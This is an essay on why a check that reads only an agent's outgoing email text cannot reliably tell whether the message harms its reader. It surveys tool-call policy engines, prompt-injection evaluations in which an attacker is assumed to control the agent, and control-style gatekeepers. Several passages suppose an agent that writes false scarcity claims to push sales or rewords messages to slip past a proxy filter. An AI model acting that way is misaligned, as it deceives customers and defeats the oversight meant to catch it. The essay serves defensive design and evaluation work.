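# Why the harm of a message to a human reader cannot be checked from its text alone

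## Messages that software agents send to people

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Such an agent can look up an order, book a meeting, pay an invoice or write to a customer. The people who deploy it usually want an automatic check on its actions before they take effect, because models make mistakes and nobody has time to read everything they produce. Such a check is routine to build for many actions, but it is much less clear what one could establish about an email or chat message to a person.

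### How an email becomes a tool call

On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions in other programs that the software around the model can run. The Model Context Protocol is a published standard for connecting models to tools, and its *Tools* (2026) describes how they communicate. The software that hosts the model, called the client, requests a list of tools from a server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the fields of a call, their types (such as text, number or list) and which are required. The model picks a tool and supplies values for the fields. The client then sends the tool's name and those values to the server in a request called the tool call. The server runs the function and returns a result, which the client passes to the model, and the model picks its next step.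 An agent repeats this loop until the task is finished.

Email fits the pattern easily. Glama's *send_email*, an entry on a website that lists such tools, takes the sending account, a list of recipients, a subject and a body, with copies to other people as an option. Another entry, Glama's *Send Email*, has a field for attachments as well. Here is a call with fields of this kind, in the protocol's format:

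```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "recipients": ["sam@example.com"],
      "subject": "Your order",
      "attachments": ["quote.pdf"],
      "body": "Hi Sam, only two units are left at this price. Maria has approved the discount, and we will ship by Friday."
    }
  }
}
```

Code can test most of these lines. The recipients must form a list, each entry must look like an email address, and the attached file must exist. The *Send Email* tool validates addresses, removes duplicates and allows at most 500 recipients. A schema check tests that a call has the required fields, each of the right type and form. Policy engines add rules about which calls an agent may make and with what values. The body, which holds nearly everything the recipient will read, has the loosest constraint. It is a free-text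 field of type "string", so an honest offer and a fraudulent one both pass the schema check.

Designers of these tools know this and give a person the chance to stop a message before it is sent. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The documentation for Macro's commercial *send email* tool instructs the agent to write the email out, ask whether to send it, and wait for approval. Glama's *Send Email* requires a confirmation field set to "True", and its description warns that a sent email cannot be undone. But the model fills in that field, so "True" is weak evidence that a person reviewed the email.

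Approval by a colleague who knows the customer and the stock is a good check, but it becomes expensive once an agent writes hundreds of messages a day. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, cite the lack of human review of most exchanges between people and AI systems as one reason for precaution. To replace human review, firms want a program that decides from a message's text whether to send it.

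### What the message to Sam contains

Suppose the agent works for an equipment supplier and Sam is a customer. The body of the email is twenty-one words long and contains four things a checker might care about.

The message makes a factual claim, that two units are left at this price, which someone could compare with a stock record. It names Sam, who will read it, and Maria, whose approval it reports. A checker cannot tell from the text which Maria this is or whether she has the power to approve a discount. The message also contains a promise to ship by Friday, which no record can confirm on Tuesday because it concerns what the supplier will do later in the week. Finally, the message presses Sam to act. "Only two units are left" both informs him about the stock and gives him a reason to hurry, so a checker cannot remove the pressure without changing the claim. Without the word "only" the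 pressure would be milder, though a reader who wants a unit would probably still feel it.

### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI system's output take effect only after the output passes a check. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a programme at the British research funder ARIA, uses the word for an AI system meant to understand the real-world consequences of an agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits.

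A year earlier Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had proposed secure hardware that checks for compliance with a formal specification before any action goes ahead. They built on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1998. In this scheme, a program comes with a mathematical proof that running it will respect certain rules. The approach is attractive because checking a proof takes little computation, even though finding one can be enormously hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a complete proof checker that takes 300 lines of Python. People can therefore use a small program they trust to control a large one they don't, whether or not the AI system that supplied the proof had good aims.

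A proof of safety has to be a proof about something. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the work among three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies auditable evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

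The evidence may be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation or, more weakly, an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

A proof that a system meets its specification "relative to the world model" guarantees less about the real world when the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a system with such a proof meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. If ε is one per cent and there are fifty steps, even a flawless proof guarantees a probability of only 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61.

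Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier £400. The world model is a ledger in which one balance falls by £400 and another rises by the same amount. The specification might require that the payee be on an approved list, that the sum be under £500 and that the balance stay above zero, so the verifier makes three comparisons. A payment can still do harm that the ledger does not represent, for instance if the invoice is fraudulent. But every effect these rules cover happens inside the bank's own systems, whose behaviour programmers defined in advance.

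The email's mechanical effect, the arrival of text in an inbox, is just as predictable and needs no gatekeeper. The effect that matters comes afterwards, when Sam reads the text, interprets it, believes or doubts it, and decides whether to place an order. That effect depends on what he thinks, so a world model would have to include him to predict it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model will often have to cover human behaviour, but they doubt that any such model could be both highly accurate and open to human inspection. They suggest that the model list a set of ways a person might behave, instead of making a single prediction, and that the verifier confirm that the specification holds for all of them. This is sound, but it seems likely to block many ordinary messages. A customer might respond to news of scarce stock with a rushed purchase that he regrets, so the gatekeeper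 would have to hold the email back unless it had information about Sam that ruled this out.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Stating this rule formally requires a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out badly can depend on all sorts of facts about the person and the circumstances. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking that would require extracting beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. The paper ranks safety specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. A plain-language rule that an opaque AI system interprets, such as "do not mislead customers", is at level 2.

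It is disputed whether guarantees of this type can cover natural language at all. Dalrymple proposed that ARIA's programme begin with demonstrations in electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks, rather than in natural language. He saw the commercial opening in work where reliability is important, beyond media, advertising and sales, the last of which includes the message to Sam. By May 2026, in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She reported that the programme had moved money into tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification, to be applied first in cybersecurity.

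### Text, context and harm

Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not the outcomes. A program with access only to an email's wording is limited in much the same way.

A text-only check is a procedure whose verdict depends only on the words of the message. A list of forbidden phrases is one. So is a powerful language model that receives only the body of the email and the question "Is this manipulative?", because the definition restricts what the procedure receives, however capable it is. Context is everything outside the text that bears on its effect: the reader's beliefs and situation, the sender's knowledge and authority, their relationship, and the facts of the world. Even a program that just looks up the stock record before it approves Sam's email has used context, so it is not text-only.

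*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites a comparative definition of harm, under which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would on balance have been better off without it. To apply this to Sam, we compare what happens if he receives the email with what happens if he doesn't. Only one of these happens, so the other has to be estimated, even afterwards. The definition also leaves out how the email got its result. Sam might end up better off after a message that worked by frightening him, and many people would still think the sender had wronged him.

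El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the influence itself, which bypasses or overrides a person's reasoning or exploits a bias in it. Outcome harm lies in what follows, such as a worse decision, lost money or damaged health. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep this distinction and define more exactly how the two are related. In their account, manipulation always involves process harm, but it leads to outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does and that change goes against the person's interests.

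A message can impair someone's reasoning without leading to a bad outcome, and the reverse can also happen. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine somebody who is persuaded, by good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The persuasion respects the person's reasoning, but the outcome is bad. Conversely, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses organ-donor forms, where changing the default answer greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. One may welcome the result and still object that it involved little deliberation. Sam's case could go either way. The hurry might stop him from comparing suppliers, and he might get a bargain anyway. Or he might think the offer over calmly for a day and buy a unit that doesn't fit his machine.

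Which harm people look for depends partly on what they can observe. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits certain manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which is a test of outcomes. A developer evaluating a model before release has no real-world outcomes to examine yet but can examine the model's behaviour, which favours attention to process.

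A gatekeeper, like the developer, must judge a message before Sam has read it. Outcome harm therefore looks like a poor target for it. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, advice to count calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and lead another, who is already underweight, to lose more. It is uncertain whether even process harm, which looks like a more promising target, can be found in the wording. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count sound arguments as rational persuasion if the reader cannot follow their language or technical vocabulary, and consider such arguments closer to manipulation in disguise. Whether a text respects a reader's reasoning therefore depends partly on the reader.

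Can a text-only check determine whether the message to Sam will harm him, in its process or outcome? If not, which narrower questions about the message can we answer with a check, and how reliably?

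## What schema and policy checks decide about an outgoing email

Firms that deploy agents already run several kinds of check on tool calls, including schema checks and policy checks. In a policy check, a program enforces rules about which tool calls an agent may make, in what order and with what values. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents such a program for agents that change orders and issue refunds. It treats permission separately from form, because permission may depend on stored records, earlier actions or what the user has seen. The email to Sam can pass both kinds of check. The schema check establishes that the tool call has the required form, and the policy check establishes that the rules permit it.

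### Fields and recipients

The weakest of these checks, on field types, confirms that the recipients form a list and that the subject and body are text. For some tools this is a good start. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a payment tool with one field for the recipient and one for the amount. Those two values make a call's effect explicit, so a program can easily restrict it. They contrast this with a tool that runs any Python program it receives as text, where simple tests on the input cannot show whether the program does what the user wanted.

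An email tool has both kinds of field. The address is like the payee, because it determines where the message goes. The body is like the Python program, except that a person interprets it. Limiting the body's length would not change its resemblance to a program, but a schema that allowed only approved sentences would.

A list of allowed recipients rules out more. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) derives a similar rule from the schema alone. In any tool that changes something, its program treats most fields as authority fields, which decide whom or what the call affects, but exempts free text, dates and fixed options. It then allows a call only if every authority value appears exactly in the user's request or the user has confirmed it. Xu and colleagues used 15 freely downloadable models to run 13,935 test episodes in which an outsider's text could redirect the agent, and the agent never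 carried out the outsider's goal.

For the email to Sam, such a rule checks that the message goes to an address the user gave. A model still writes the body from the request and whatever the agent has read, and Xu and colleagues state that this text "is not constrained". The rule would pass the email whether the stock figure in it was true or false.

### Order, data and meaning

Some rules need a record of what the agent has already done. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates these history-based checks from checks on single calls. For example, a supplier could block the email tool until the agent has looked up the stock. This rule would stop an agent from writing to Sam without looking, but it would not stop an agent that found forty units from writing that two are left.

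A stronger rule compares a value in one call with data that an earlier call returned. For example, the address must match the one on Sam's order, and the attachment must be the file that the quoting tool produced. Code can make these exact comparisons reliably. It could check the stock figure just as easily if the email tool had a number field for it. But in the message to Sam, the figure is part of a sentence, and the agent could have expressed the same fact as "we're down to our last pair", so a program has to interpret the wording before it can compare the figure with the earlier data.

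When code cannot answer a question about a message's meaning, policy writers use a semantic check, which puts a narrow yes-or-no question to a language model. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a way to translate written rules into programs that combine code with semantic checks. If a rule requires an agent to decline political topics in at most ten words, code counts the words and a language model checks whether the message discusses politics.

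Semantic checks can catch problems in an email's body. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a manager's agent asks whether Alex is free for a meeting this week. The first draft of the reply mentions doctor's appointments and stress over a failed client pitch. Semantic rules block this draft based on its text, and a second draft passes. The disclosure is visible in the text, but its seriousness also depends on who is asking.

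For the email to Sam, the question might be "Does this email give the stock level in this record?" A language model can answer that only if it receives both the email and the record.

### How Sapien writes and enforces a policy

Sapien, the policy engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, combines all of these checks. They argue that no fixed set of rules suits an assistant with many jobs. For example, sending money is appropriate when the user has asked the assistant to refund someone, but it is theft when the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request.

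This model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation at this stage, so hostile text in emails, web pages or files cannot influence the rules. It drafts a policy with a rationale, then reviews the draft against a checklist that covers valid syntax and whether the policy permits the lookups the task needs. Its instructions are to write tests in code wherever possible and to use semantic checks only for properties that code cannot test.

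Suppose a sales manager types "Look up the stock of the P40 and tell sam@example.com how many are left." In a simplified version of Sapien's notation, the policy might be:

```
get_stock(item="P40")@stock .
send_email(recipients=["sam@example.com"],
           body=PREDICATE(gives_stock_level))

def gives_stock_level(body):
    return verify_with_ai(
        "Does this email give the stock level in this record?",
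        stock.result, body)
```

The dot means "then", so the agent cannot send the email until it has looked up the stock. The marker "@stock" saves the result of the lookup for later tests. The policy fixes the recipient, and the function "verify_with_ai" sends the question to a language model, along with the record and the body but not the rest of the agent's history. The policy doesn't mention the subject line or the attachments, so Sapien leaves them unconstrained.

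To enforce the policy, Sapien turns it into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted calls. It tracks which states the agent could be in and which results it has saved. Before each tool call, Sapien looks for a permitted step that matches. If it finds none, it blocks the call and reports the failed test to the agent, which can then try again. Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", depend on instructions in a document. The policy for these initially lacks some rules, which Sapien generates once the agent has fetched the document.

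The email to Sam would probably pass the policy above. If two units are left, the answer to the semantic question is yes. The policy doesn't cover Maria's approval or the promise to ship by Friday, although the manager asked for neither. The model could have written a stricter question, such as whether the email contains anything besides the stock level. That would have caught both sentences, though probably not the word "only".

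Even a perfect policy of this kind protects the manager more than it protects Sam. Tiffany and colleagues want the policy to reflect the user's intent, and they leave other safeguards to refuse harmful requests, such as writing a scam email. If the manager asked the agent to tell Sam that two units are left when there are forty, a policy that matched the request would allow the lie.

### What Sapien ruled out and what it missed

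Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo's 97 short tasks, such as office work, banking and travel booking, and Toolathlon's 108 longer tasks, which involve 32 software applications. They paired the tasks with hostile goals. For each pair, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, then worked out whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the hostile goal. The results therefore describe the policies and don't depend on how well the agent resists attacks.

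| Test collection | Hostile cases | Ruled out by a list of allowed tools | Ruled out by Sapien | Share of Sapien's misses that turned on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% | 82.1% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% | 84% |

The figures for Toolathlon are lower because its hostile goals, which Tiffany and colleagues wrote themselves, use the same tools and data as the user's own task. A policy therefore cannot just forbid those tools. It also cannot just forbid the email tool for an agent that writes to customers, because the agent has to use it.

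In most of the misses that depended on meaning, the harmful part was content the agent wrote, such as a file, a message body or its final reply. In the others, the user had delegated part of the task to a source that an attacker could alter. The remaining misses on Toolathlon came from policies that were looser than necessary. On AgentDojo, most of the rest came from read-only tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted to avoid blocking legitimate searches.

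The analysis assumes that an attacker fools every semantic check, since a language model that reads hostile text may be misled by it. These cases therefore do not show that the checks actually failed. Under this assumption, a policy with a well-chosen question about the body scores no better on that body than a policy with no question. If the semantic checks worked even some of the time, Sapien would stop more than the table shows. The figures for what Sapien ruled out are fairly trustworthy because, under the same assumption, they do not depend on a language model's judgement of a message.

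A single goal also distorts the AgentDojo results. It requires only a sentence in the agent's final reply, which involves no tool call, so no rule about tool calls can prevent it. This goal accounts for 36% of the successes against Sapien on AgentDojo. Xu and colleagues, who excluded it from their own success rate, count it in 20 of the 949 pairs. Without those pairs, Sapien would have ruled out roughly 95% to 97% of the cases, and about 72% of its misses would still have depended on meaning.

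The policies sometimes interfered with legitimate work. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without it. Sapien blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, and the agent followed only 17 of these with a call that the policy allowed. Most of the blocked calls were actions that the agent had no other way to perform, including emails whose body failed a test. Tiffany and colleagues also describe semantic checks that applied the request's wording too literally. One rejected a change to the user's "standing order" for rent because the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment.

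### Policies compiled from written rules

An equipment supplier might prefer to start from its own rulebook, which applies to every request. Two systems that turn written rules into programs treat free text very differently.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model only to prepare the rules. The model matches each sentence of the rulebook to a condition from a fixed, human-written list and to the tools that the condition governs. The resulting rule either forbids a tool call while the condition holds or blocks the call until it does. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a test of the cabin class that runs before any change to a flight. Such tests use facts from tool results and the user's own words, never from the agent's claims. Decisions take microseconds. In a simulated airline service, the rules reduced the share of record-changing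 calls that violated the written policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, measured with a separate, handwritten set of rules.

The fixed list of 34 conditions, which covers three areas of customer service, also determines what NOMOS can enforce. For messages, Yu and colleagues added a condition that detects links the user never mentioned, and no other condition in their published rules checks the body of a message. The list has no condition for a rule such as "do not mislead customers", so NOMOS would not enforce it. Yu and colleagues treat rules about what an agent may say as outside the system's scope.

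They ran into the same limit with a rule that the simulated airline did have, which requires the agent to list the details of a change and then get a "yes" from the customer. Their handwritten rules for counting violations test for the "yes" but not for the list, because they considered the list impossible to check by machine. If the agent described the change wrongly, the customer's "yes" does little to show consent to the actual change.

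On AgentDojo's messaging tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, the agent completed 90.5% without NOMOS and 14.3% with it. Many of these tasks require the agent to write to a channel or open a link that it has found by reading, but NOMOS's rules permitted only targets that the user had named. If the manager had asked for a reply to "the customer who wrote about the P40", the same rules would have blocked the email to Sam. Sapien can handle this request because its policy can require that the address belong to the sender of an email the agent has read. NOMOS's rules could also be too lenient. They allowed one email that contained private details the user had not asked to send, because the user had named the address.

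The other system can express far more. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a written request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model writes a policy function in Python, together with a set of logical conditions that the function must satisfy. After a step that resolves ambiguities and a round of automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. The usual notation for such a claim is a Hoare triple:

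{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>}

It means that if the precondition *C*<sub>pre</sub> holds before the policy function *p* runs, the postcondition *C*<sub>post</sub> holds afterwards. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to review the conditions, because a language model writes them and may misread the request.

The VeriGuard paper compares its method with a language model that judges directly whether each action complies with the policy. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, no attack in the main benchmark succeeded against either method, but the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the direct judge. The other two benchmarks test who may see which patient records and who may perform which actions on websites. High scores on all three are good evidence about permissions, but little evidence about whether a message is true or how it affects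 its reader.

VeriGuard uses a language model to read free text, which NOMOS mostly leaves unexamined. Each time the agent is about to act, the model extracts the typed inputs that the policy function needs, such as a list of recipients, from the agent's instructions, output and other available context. A supplier could therefore add a true-or-false input called "misleading" and block any email for which it is true. Nagini could prove that the function always follows this rule, but the proof would not cover whether the language model was right to enter "false" for the email to Sam. The check would amount to the plain-language rule that Dalrymple and colleagues place at level 2 of their scale, with a verified program around it. A more capable model would interpret the wording better, but it would still need to know what Sam believes.

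## The argument that text alone cannot settle harm

Schema and policy checks test the form of the email to Sam and the agent's permission to send it. If the supplier adds a program that decides from the body alone whether the email will harm Sam, that program must sometimes be wrong.

Let *m* be the text of a message and *c* a context in which the agent sends it. *H*(*m*, *c*) is 1 if sending *m* in *c* harms the reader, and 0 if it does not. A text-only check is then a function *f*(*m*) with two values, "pass" and "block". The argument has three premises:

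1. An agent can send the same text *m* in different contexts.
2. For many texts, *H*(*m*, *c*) is 1 in some of these contexts and 0 in others.
3. A text-only check gives one verdict on *m* for all of them.

The check is therefore wrong in at least one context for every text that fits premise 2, because it either passes the text even where it does harm or blocks the text even where it is harmless.

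Premise 3 only restates the definition of a text-only check. A check that decided at random could give different verdicts on the same text, but it would block that text equally often in harmful and harmless contexts. Premise 1 is hard to dispute for an agent that writes to hundreds of customers about stock. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2.

### One email, two contexts

In one context, the supplier has two units left, a van leaves on Thursday, and Maria, the head of sales, approved the discount this morning. Sam asked for a quote last week and has already compared prices. The email gives him the information he wanted, and he orders a unit that suits him. He is no worse off than he would have been without the email, so *H* is 0.

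In another context, the warehouse holds forty units and Maria has never heard of the discount. Sam has bought from this supplier for ten years and trusts its emails. He turns down a cheaper offer from another firm because he thinks the last units are about to be sold. Without the email he would have accepted that offer and paid less, so *H* is 1.

The body of the email is the same in both cases. A check that passes it lets the supplier cheat Sam when there are forty units, and a check that blocks it keeps useful news from him when there are two.

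Checking the stock record would distinguish these two contexts, but not all contexts. Suppose every statement in the email is true, but Sam's machine needs a different model. With a day to think, he would have checked the fitting, but he hurries and orders the wrong unit. The record confirms the email, and Sam is still worse off because of a fact about him that no stock record contains.

Advice from language models shows the same pattern. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates advice from 1 (highly dangerous for this user) to 7 (exceptionally safe for this user). In two case studies, the same advice scores 5 when the evaluation ignores who the user is and 2 or 3 when it includes the user's circumstances. These cases are illustrations from a larger dataset, so they are evidence that the score can drop this far, but not that it often does.

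### The lowest possible error rate

It follows from the three premises that a text-only check makes errors, and a supplier will want to know how many. Suppose the agent sends one text 1,000 times and 50 of those messages do harm. A check that passes the text makes 50 errors by missing the harmful messages, while a check that blocks it makes 950 by stopping the harmless ones. The best possible error rate on this text is therefore 5 per cent. Blocking a random share *q* of the messages would not help, because the expected number of errors is 50(1 − *q*) + 950*q*, or 50 + 900*q*, which is smallest when *q* is zero.

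The same reasoning works for any text. Let *P*(harm | *m*) be the probability that a message does harm, given that its text is *m*. Passing the text is wrong with this probability, and blocking it is wrong with probability *P*(no harm | *m*). The best verdict is whichever is less likely to be wrong. To get the lowest error rate that any text-only check can reach, we average over messages and weight each text by how often the agent sends it:

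lowest error rate = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *P*(*m*) · min(*P*(harm | *m*), *P*(no harm | *m*))

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error rate. Here is a calculation for an agent that sends only three texts, with invented figures:

| Text | Sendings | Harmful | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email about the last two units | 1,000 | 50 | Pass | 50 |
| "Your invoice is attached." | 1,000 | 2 | Pass | 2 |
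| "Reply with your card number to keep your discount." | 500 | 450 | Block | 50 |
| All texts | 2,500 | 502 | | 102 |

The best text-only check has an error rate of 102 in 2,500, or about 4 per cent, yet it passes every copy of the email to Sam, including the 50 that do harm. Its error rate on that email is low only because few of the copies do harm.

A supplier may well think that cheating a customer is worse than holding back a harmless email. If each missed harm counts *k* times as much as each harmless message stopped, passing the first text gives a weighted error of 50*k* and blocking it gives 950, so blocking is better once *k* is above 19. The value of *k* determines which kind of error the check makes, but no value eliminates both kinds.

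### Why a cleverer judge does not help

These errors come from missing information. No one can work out from the words of the email how many units are in the warehouse or which model fits Sam's machine. A better language model may still be worth having, because existing checks probably make more errors than the minimum the formula gives. It can get closer to that minimum, but not below it while it reads the same text.

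By contrast, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove a limit that comes from computing time. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are some harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, although a filter with enough time could.

More information lowers the minimum number of errors. Suppose the check on the 1,000 emails about the last two units can also use the stock record. The record contradicts 60 of the emails, and 40 of those 60 do harm. Of the other 940, ten do harm, perhaps because the customer ordered the wrong model in a hurry. The check blocks the 60 and passes the rest, so it stops 20 harmless emails and misses ten harmful ones, making 30 errors instead of 50. More importantly, the number of customers harmed falls from 50 to ten.

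### What a guarantee would require

An error rate describes an average over many messages. Someone who wants a gatekeeper in the sense of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" wants assurance about each message that goes out. For a text-only check, this assurance requires a strict rule:

*m* may pass only if *H*(*m*, *c*) = 0 for every admitted context *c*

The admitted contexts are all those in which the agent might send the message. The rule blocks a text if it would be harmful in any of them, however unlikely. If the rule covered all conceivable contexts, it would match the highest level on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use to rank world models, where there is no world model and the specification has to hold in every possible world.

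Most emails worth sending would fail this test, as the email to Sam does. A designer who still wants a guarantee can change one of four parts of the rule.

1. The agent can send fewer messages. It chooses from texts that people have examined beforehand and found harmless in every admitted context.
2. The supplier can admit fewer contexts. It might let the agent write only to customers who already own the same model, or promise every buyer a free return within thirty days. The promise removes contexts in which a hurried order leaves Sam with a unit he can't use.
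3. The check can see the context. A check *f*(*m*, *c*) that saw all of *c* would need to establish only that *H*(*m*, *c*) = 0 in the context that actually holds. A real check sees part of it, such as the stock record, so the message must be harmless in every admitted context that agrees with what the check has seen.
4. The check can test a narrower property than harm, such as whether the stock figure in the email matches the record.

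The rule has no other part to change, but a designer can combine these four changes. For example, a check on the stock figure tests a narrower property and also needs access to part of the context.

Each change has a drawback. An agent limited to approved texts cannot answer an unexpected question, and a rule about which customers it may contact leaves the others unserved. Access to context costs money and sometimes reduces privacy. A narrower property leaves out some of the harm, and it may become a worse guide once an agent has learned to satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can track it well in ordinary cases but stop tracking it when a system optimises for the proxy. For example, if a check blocked emails with the word "only", an agent under pressure to sell might write that the P40 usually sells out by the weekend.

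### How often context changes the verdict

Even if true, Premise 2 would matter little in practice if context rarely changed the verdict on a text. The most direct evidence on how often it does comes from research on toxic online comments, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion.

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of raters saw each comment alone, and another also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The groups gave different labels to 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. With context, nine of these changed from non-toxic to toxic and four changed the other way. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with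 10,000 posts. The label, toxic or non-toxic, stayed the same for 94.7 per cent of them.

On these figures, a text-only check would agree with an informed judge about 95 per cent of the time, but it could still miss most harmful comments, because most comments are plainly harmless with or without context and account for most of the agreement. In the Wikipedia sample, raters who saw the context called 16 comments toxic. Raters who did not see it called 11 toxic, including only seven of those 16, so they missed nine toxic comments and flagged four that were acceptable in context. The numbers are small, and with three raters per comment in each group, some of these 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement.

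The yes-or-no label also hides smaller shifts. Xenos and colleagues gave each post a score, the share of raters who found it toxic. When raters saw the previous post, this score fell for 24.3 per cent of posts and rose for 9.6 per cent. Some of these changes are probably noise, since ten people rated each post without context and only five rated it with context. Others were too large to be noise. For a post calling someone a "tattle tale", the score rose from about 37 per cent to 80 per cent when raters saw the post it answered.

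One previous post is very little context. Menini and colleagues (2021), whose work *Graphically Speaking* (2025) reviews, had raters label 8,000 tweets with and without all the earlier messages in the thread. The share labelled abusive fell from 18 to 10 per cent with context, so at least 640 labels must have changed, and more if raters labelled some tweets abusive only with context.

With context, raters judged a larger share of comments toxic in the Wikipedia study and a smaller share of tweets abusive. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), context led raters to find toxicity in posts about Muslims, women and Black people that had looked benign without it, but had the opposite effect for posts about the other groups. A developer therefore cannot correct a text-only check by making it uniformly stricter or more lenient.

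Toxicity is also unusually easy to check from text alone, because many insults are recognisable from their wording. The raters were outsiders who judged how a comment came across, so their verdict did not depend on whether the comment was true or what its reader did next. The harm in the email to Sam may depend on both. Context probably matters more for such messages, though the toxicity studies do not measure this.

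*H*(*m*, *c*) may not always have a definite value. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), raters agreed unanimously about the toxicity of only 66 per cent of recorded speech samples at the first attempt. Some disagreements came from missing context. In one Spanish sample, the raters could not tell whom or what the speaker was calling a monster. Others may have come from different standards, which more context would not settle. Where people disagree about what counts as harm, someone has to choose a standard before the formula can be applied, and the argument then holds as before.

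*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) draws a more radical conclusion, locating toxicity in the whole event, including the norms that a comment breaks and the stress it causes its audience. It argues that most classifiers that use context still treat toxicity as a fixed property of the text and use the context as a clue to it. Writing harm as *H*(*m*, *c*) rather than *H*(*m*) makes an assumption similar to the paper's, but needs no particular theory of what the harm consists of.

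These studies also suggest that letting a check see the context may not help and can even make it less accurate, although an ideal judge could ignore any information it didn't need. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers on a larger set of comments and found no evidence that the previous comment helped. Menini and colleagues got worse results when they added every relevant earlier post to the classifier's input, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). Xenos and colleagues did find a benefit, but only among posts whose toxicity depended noticeably on context. Such posts are so rare in ordinary test sets that the improvement disappears in the average. The classifiers in the 2020 and 2021 papers were much weaker than today's language models, so their results are poor evidence of how well a current model would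 use a thread or a stock record.

### What a text reveals about its context

Another objection is that words are often good evidence of the situation behind them. For example, a reader can tell that an email asking for a card number to "keep your discount" is probably a fraud without knowing who sent it. The formula already accounts for this, because *P*(harm | *m*) includes everything that an ideal judge could infer from the text. If a text fully reveals its context, this probability is 0 or 1 and the text adds nothing to the lowest error rate. The errors come from texts that fit both harmful and harmless contexts.

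Xenos and colleagues trained a language model to predict, from a post alone, how much its toxicity score would change if raters saw the previous post. Given one context-sensitive post and one other post, the model ranked the context-sensitive one higher about 80 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. They suggest that moderators could use such a model to decide when to look at the previous post. This is a sensible use, but the model predicts only that context matters. A reader may see that a reply such as "NO!!" needs context, but can't tell from the reply alone whether it answers a cruel joke or a harmless offer.

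A text-only check can accept the claims in an agent's emails only by relying on the agent's honesty and accuracy, which the supplier installed the check to test. This is true even in a stronger version of the objection, where the agent writes "only two units are left" exactly when two units are left. The sentence is then perfect evidence about the stock, and the check could safely treat it as true. But an agent that has misread the record, or has learned that claims of scarcity increase sales, writes the same sentence. Statements such as "Maria has approved the discount" have the same weakness, because they look like context but contain only what the agent has chosen to report.

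### Blocking whatever is doubtful

A cautious supplier might set the check to block any message that could be harmful. This is the strict rule from above, and it can provide a real guarantee, but it also blocks the 950 harmless emails in every 1,000. That hurts customers as well as the supplier. A customer who never hears about the last two units may have to stop work for a week while he waits for a new delivery. If the blocked message is a warning about a faulty part, someone could be injured.

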